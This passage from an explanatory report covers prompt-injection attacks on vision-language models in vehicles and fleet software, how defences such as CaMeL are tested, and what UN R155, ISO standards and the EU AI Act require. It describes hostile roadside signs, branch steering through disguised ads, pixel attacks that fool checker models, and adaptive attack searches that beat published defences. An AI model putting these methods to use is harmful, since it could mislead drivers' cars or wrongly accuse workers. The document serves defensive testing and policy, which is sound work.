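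The plan is fixed and has no step that changes the driver's account, so the clip can't add one. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes the same point formally about agents with two models. An injection can't add a tool call to a fixed plan, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan will then use that answer.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injection attacks in AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that use text tools, while completing a comparable share of tasks. Someone still has to write and update its policies. A policy that often asks the user to approve unfamiliar recipients also causes the same fatigue as any other frequent prompt.

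### Applying the design to images

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so its plan has to include a branch for each thing that might appear there. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in the AgentDojo tests.

With the protection, a Claude agent completed 28.4% of 109 tasks at the first attempt and 56.9% within five attempts, although it could complete all of them unprotected. A road is even less predictable than a computer screen, and a car can't make repeated attempts at a junction. A complete plan for a drive is therefore unlikely to be practical, but a planner could still restrict the VLM to fixed questions with approved responses.

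Those responses allow another kind of attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. The attacker makes the vision model report something false so that the agent follows a legitimate branch of the plan that suits the attacker. In their tests, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice made the agent click through to a malicious site. The plan already allowed the agent to deal with cookie notices, so the attacker did not need to add an action.

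The researchers tried to catch these errors by checking the screen against the page's underlying code and by asking a second model. The first check stopped a simple version of the disguised advertisement but failed against a different type of banner. A computed pixel attack got past the second model even when the researchers set it to be very cautious. A later defence, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), includes limits on which web hosts the agent can contact. A similar limit on a car's destinations could reduce the damage from a false report even if the report goes undetected.

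### Why a permitted action can still be wrong

A car's plan might be to take an approved detour if the road ahead is closed. A false closure sign can trigger the detour just by making the VLM report that the road is closed. Separating control from data stops the sign from adding a new command, but it doesn't verify the closure.

Source tags can miss part of this influence. Suppose a plan sends a standard message to an insurer if a clip shows a collision. The company wrote every word of the message, so the tags would mark the text as trustworthy, even though the clip determined whether the system sent it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tracking data without tracking such choices is not always enough. In its example, the plan's choice of branch reveals private information that the plan never sends directly. A stricter system would also tag the decision to send the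 message as coming from the clip.

Even a perfect tag records only where a statement came from, not whether it is true. If an injected clip makes a model falsely report that a driver was asleep, CaMeL can keep the report away from the tool that suspends accounts and send it only to the right manager, but the manager still receives a false accusation.

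## How should a defence be tested, and what do the rules require?

A convincing test would expose a complete vehicle to real signs and sounds, let attackers who know the defence try to beat it, and measure how much the defence impairs ordinary driving. No public test of a driving VLM seems to have done all three. The main UN rule on vehicle cyber security requires makers to assess risks and test their protections, but it does not mention roadside signs or set a maximum attack success rate.

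### Answers, commands and harm

An attack can change a model's answer without changing the system's action, and a changed action does not always hurt anyone. A test should record the answer, the action and any resulting harm separately.

| System | Changed answer | Changed command | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model | The model decides to proceed | The control software releases the brakes | The car hits someone |
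| Cabin assistant | The reply contains the attacker's instruction | A tool sends a message | A stranger learns where the driver is |
| Fleet analytics | A clip description blames the driver | An agent suspends the driver's account | The driver loses a shift |

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between answers and commands. They placed computed patches in the CARLA simulator to attack three complete driving systems from a public competition. They had the parameters of each system's model but could not change the rest of its software.

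Patches designed to stop the vehicle worked on all three systems. Patches designed to steer it changed the model's predicted path, but the steering commands stayed normal. One reason was a rule in two of the systems, NEAT and TCP, that made the software steer towards the next GPS point on the route if the model's path pointed too far from it. When the researchers switched off this rule in TCP, the patch made the car leave its lane. NEAT still steered normally without the rule, probably because of the controller that turns its planned path into steering.

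None of these systems uses a VLM, and the patches contained no readable instructions. The results still show that a success rate measured on a model alone can badly overstate one danger (steering) while representing another (stopping) fairly. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a similar finding that attacks causing more than 70% misdetection in one component could still fail to affect the whole driving system.

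The three stages multiply:

P(harm) = P(answer) × P(command | answer) × P(harm | command)

Suppose a sign changes 80% of answers, 10% of those changed answers get past the other checks, and 5% of the resulting commands injure someone. The overall injury rate is 0.4%. Reporting only the 80% would exaggerate the risk. The 0.4% is not enough on its own either, because it depends on the other checks, and an attacker could choose a junction where they are weak.

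*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes a simulator that keeps this kind of record, linking each attack to the receiving software's decision, the command it selected and what happened in traffic. Its 76 attack profiles use messages between vehicles and roadside equipment instead of camera images, but the same kind of log would also work for tests that use signs.

### What to compare

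A test needs several conditions, each with the defence switched on and off.

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No sign | Mistakes the system makes anyway |
| A board with neutral words | The effect of having any text in view |
| A genuine temporary sign | Whether the defence hides or ignores useful signs |
| A hostile sign from a fixed set | Resistance to known attacks |
| A hostile sign designed against the defence | Resistance to an adaptive attack |

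A test needs a condition with no sign because some models make the attacker's chosen mistake without any attack, as InternVL did in a third of the driving trials by Burbano and colleagues. Testers should also use the attackers' signs in different places from those where the signs were designed.

The signs should also be printed objects. Wong and colleagues found that their stopping patch failed, even in a simulator, until they adjusted its colours for the lighting. A test of a cabin assistant should play the attack sound in a moving car and record it with the car's microphones. If the assistant can open voice messages, the test should also supply the same sound as a file.

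Tests of driving defences should be closed-loop. *Beyond Crash* (2026) is a useful example because it runs attacks in closed-loop simulation and on a small physical car. It counts successful hijacks separately from red-light and stop-sign violations, and it tests the attack against defences designed for adversarial patches.

Measuring the cost to normal driving requires ordinary trips with no attacker. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) has 100 simulated scenarios, including roundabouts, merging and sudden braking, and scores each one as

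S = S_route × S_safety × S_efficiency

Suppose a defence raises the safety score from 0.90 to 0.95 but lowers efficiency from 0.90 to 0.80 because the car keeps hesitating. If route completion stays at 0.95, the total falls from 0.77 to 0.72. A carmaker might accept that trade, so a report should give all three scores as well as the total.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a defence stops every attack in 300 independent trials. If the true attack success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence solves

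(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The test therefore supports a claim that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. When there are no successes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so supporting a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials. A single success in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation works only if the trials are independent. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 300 frames of one sign in ten seconds, but those frames share the same wording, typeface, place and light, so their results tend to match. A standard correction for such groups is

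n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per sign, and ρ runs from 0 if results for the same sign are unrelated to 1 if they are always identical. With ten signs, 30 frames of each and ρ = 0.5, the 300 frames are worth about 19 independent trials. No successes would then allow a true rate of about 14%. If all 300 frames show one sign and ρ is 1, they count as a single trial, which allows a rate of up to 95%.

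Published tests often have this problem. MohajerAnsari and colleagues tried their improved traffic-sign classifiers on a real speed limit sign with printed patches stuck to it. Accuracy rose from 6 of 16 cases to 12. But all 16 cases used the same sign, photographed at four distances and shown to four classifiers, so they are weak evidence of how the method would do on other signs.

Even with a large independent sample, the 1% limit applies only to signs chosen in the same way as those in the test. It doesn't cover an attacker who finds the one design in a thousand that works and prints it repeatedly.

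### What adaptive attackers did to published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The automated attacks generate wordings, score how close each one comes to success, and use the best to write the next batch. The table shows results for some of the defences against prompt injection.

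| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Above 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95 |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96 |
| PromptGuard | Uses a separate detector | Above 90 |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector | 71 |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool use | 95 |

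A fixed set of attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. A developer who stopped testing there would have thought all three worked. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time even before the researchers gave it details of how the defence worked.

More than 500 people took part in an online competition. On a selected set of scenarios, they collectively beat every defence, while automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. A maker should therefore hire human attackers and tell them how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues also checked successful attacks by hand, because a model that judges the results can be fooled.

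All of these attacks used text, and some received a detector's confidence score after each attempt, which someone holding up a sign would not get from a passing car. The success rates may therefore not carry over to roads. Nasr and colleagues also set no limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They still see some value in detectors, which can stop less skilled attackers.

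The study also argues, from earlier research on image models, that training gives real resistance only if developers keep optimising the attacks throughout. SecPO does this and passed an adaptive test, but its own developers ran that test, so passing one run by an outside team would be stronger evidence.

### What existing benchmarks measure

The benchmark in *RoboDriveVLM*, published in December 2025, tests whether driving models still plan a good path when something corrupts their input. It uses 250 scenes from nuScenes, with 5,689 frames, and 11 kinds of interference. Six, such as fog and darkness, affect the sensors. The other five affect the text prompt and include missing words, a driver's commands, passengers' conversation and an injected phrase that tells the model to reply with a nonsense word.

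| System | Invalid answers after injection | Share of frames (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM, as rebuilt by the researchers | 673 | 12 |
| OpenEMMA, as rebuilt by the researchers | 2,490 | 44 |
| RoboDriveVLM | 2,916 | 51 |
| RoboDriveVLM with adaptation | 32 | 0.6 |

The fall from 2,916 to 32 came after the researchers adapted the model using 32 samples from the test data. It shows that the model can adjust to an attack it has already seen, but not how it would handle new wording.

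The collision figures are misleading in another way. Under the injection, RoboDriveVLM's collision rate without adaptation fell from 0.14% to 0.10%, as if the attack had made it safer. This happened because the calculation leaves out frames where the model gave no valid path, which were half of the total. The researchers correct for this with

MCC = (collision rate under attack / normal collision rate) × (1 + invalid answers / all answers)

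Even so, the model's corrected score was 101%, where 100% means no change. A model that failed to plan in half of the frames therefore looks almost unaffected. The benchmark does not include the car's fallback, which would determine what the car does in those frames.

Ordinary conversation also caused failures. When the researchers added passengers' remarks about the route to the prompt, OpenEMMA gave 2,919 invalid answers, more than under the deliberate attack. But all of these phrases entered as typed text, so the benchmark does not measure injection through a camera or microphone. The frames are also recordings, so the model's decisions could not change later frames.

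Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge*, describe a competition that comes closer to testing the camera route. Fifty-four teams altered images from six vehicle cameras to make driving models answer questions wrongly. They could also add text to the end of each question. In the final phase, they knew that one target would be DriveLM's own model but not that the other was Dolphins. The score for each question was

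(100 − correctness) × image similarity × 0.99^(characters added)

An attack that reduced the answer's correctness to 20 and kept the images 95% similar would score 76. Adding 20 characters to the question would lower that to 62, so several teams put most or all of their effort into the images. The winning team scored 76.63 without changing any questions, by blurring small areas of the images and scattering characters across them. Another team wrote short phrases into all six views and scored 60.63. Zhang and colleagues conclude that text in camera images is a persistent weakness in driving models.

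The competition rewarded any wrong answer, whether or not the model followed an instruction. Its formula also has no baseline, so if a model scored 70 for correctness on unaltered images, an attacker would earn 30 points for submitting them unchanged. The teams edited digital images and did not test their attacks on moving vehicles.

Other benchmarks cover different parts of the problem.

- The one that Li and colleagues built for *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* measures, besides harmful actions, how often written instructions stop a simulated robot from planning its normal task. Planning success fell by about 77% for Qwen3-VL and 57% for GPT-4o.
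- *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) tests driving in a closed loop with 15 hostile instructions, but supplies them as language commands.
- *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026) is the most relevant to fleet analytics. Some of its 1,083 attacks appear briefly in a video and try to change how a model classifies it or where the system sends it. The researchers fixed each attack in advance, so none adapts to a defence.

No public benchmark seems to test a driving VLM against printed instructions in a closed loop while letting attackers adapt. The August 2026 survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* records where researchers tested each attack, and its entries for CHAI and similar work list simulations, physical scenes and robots.

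### What the rules and standards ask of a carmaker

UN Regulation 155 is the main cyber security rule for vehicles in the EU and other markets that apply it. It requires a maker to have a certified system for managing cyber security, and each certificate lasts at most three years (Official Journal of the European Union, *UN Regulation No. 155*, 2025). For every vehicle type, the maker must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect against the risks it finds and test those protections before approval. The approval authority also tests a vehicle, focusing on the highest risks.

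These duties continue after sale. The maker must monitor vehicles for attacks and report at least once a year on new attacks and whether its protections still work. It must also notify the authority of any change that affects the vehicle's cyber security performance. A new driving model could respond differently to the same sign, so a careful maker would repeat its sign tests after each major model update.

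The regulation requires "appropriate and sufficient testing" but does not specify how many attacks to try or how many may succeed. A maker could therefore test a fixed set of signs and argue that this was sufficient. An authority that knew the results of adaptive testing would have good reason to disagree.

Three international standards give more detail. They are voluntary in themselves, but makers can use them to support their case for approval.

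| Standard | What it asks a maker to examine | How it could apply to signs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434 | How someone could attack the vehicle, and how serious that would be | List a hostile sign as an attack path and rate how easy it is |
| ISO 21448 | Whether the vehicle can be dangerous when nothing is broken | Test confusing but innocent text, such as a billboard that says "turn right" |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Whether errors in an AI component can make the vehicle unsafe | Show that the training and test data cover temporary signs |

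The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* notes that Regulation 155 maps closely to ISO/SAE 21434. Under that standard, makers identify what needs protection, then the threats to it, then the paths an attack could take. One of its methods rates an attack by the time, skill, knowledge, opportunity and equipment it needs. An attack using a printed sign needs little equipment, but finding wording that works on a private model could take more knowledge. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* argues that the method suits systems with predictable behaviour better than language models, whose answers vary.

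ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by a system's limits or foreseeable misuse rather than by a fault. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this kind of safety work to AI components, including their data, design, testing and monitoring in use.

### Is a misleading sign a cyberattack?

A deliberate hostile sign is probably both a cyberattack and a safety limitation, though no official text seems to settle the question. Regulation 155 defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A cardboard sign exploits a weakness in an electronic component, even though the sign itself is not electronic. The regulation's list of threats includes false messages, information from untrusted sources and interference with sensors. It does not mention signs, but vehicle makers must also consider "any other relevant risk".

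ISO 21448 excludes cyber security threats, so it would cover an ordinary billboard that confuses the car, but the same words from an attacker would fall to the security team. The model's weakness is the same in both cases, and after an incident it may be unclear why the sign was there. The safety team could then dismiss the sign as an attack while the security team dismisses it as a perception error. A maker could avoid this by giving both teams the same set of sign tests.

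### UN rules on automated driving

A new UN regulation for fully automated driving was not yet in force in early December 2026. The UN's vehicle rules forum adopted the text on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), and UN News (2026) expected it to take effect about a month later. But the United Nations (2026) did not formally notify countries of the draft until 30 July, which started a six-month period for objections. The regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

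It will require makers to present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Makers must support their claims with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and vehicles must record safety-relevant data. For an injection attack, a useful record would include the camera images and the model's outputs as well as speed and braking.

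The regulation covers systems that do all of the driving, so supervised products such as Li Auto's would fall outside it. Guidance on what evidence makers should provide was still a draft earlier in the year, and a revised version was due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A request for tests with hostile signs would fit well in that guidance.

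### The EU AI Act and fleet software added after sale

The EU AI Act treats driving systems and worker monitoring differently. Under Article 2, most of its duties for high-risk AI do not apply directly to safety components of approved vehicles. The European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

Annex III of the Act lists software that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk. This would cover a product that scores drivers from video, but probably not one that only searches for clips. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs, explicitly including inputs designed to make a model err. The written rules therefore give a driver-scoring tool a more explicit duty to resist a sign designed to mislead it than they give the car.

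These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for worker monitoring, so fleet operators need to check which date now applies.

Carmakers have limited responsibility for fleet software added later. Regulation 155 requires them to secure any space the vehicle provides for running aftermarket software, and to consider attacks through outside apps and plug-in devices. It does not make them responsible for how a separate camera company's cloud service describes a clip. A carmaker that runs the fleet service itself must also consider attacks on the servers that support its vehicles.

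For a driver-scoring product in the EU, the AI Act places most duties on the supplier, including accuracy, security and documentation. The employer must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and tell workers it is in use. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds security duties for makers of connected products sold separately, such as dashcams, but most of these duties start only in December 2027.

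A fleet operator can also take on the supplier's duties without meaning to. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, this happens if a company changes the purpose of an AI system in a way that makes it high-risk. An operator that connected a general-purpose model to its video records and used it to decide which drivers to suspend could well fall under this rule, and would then have to show that the system resists injected content.
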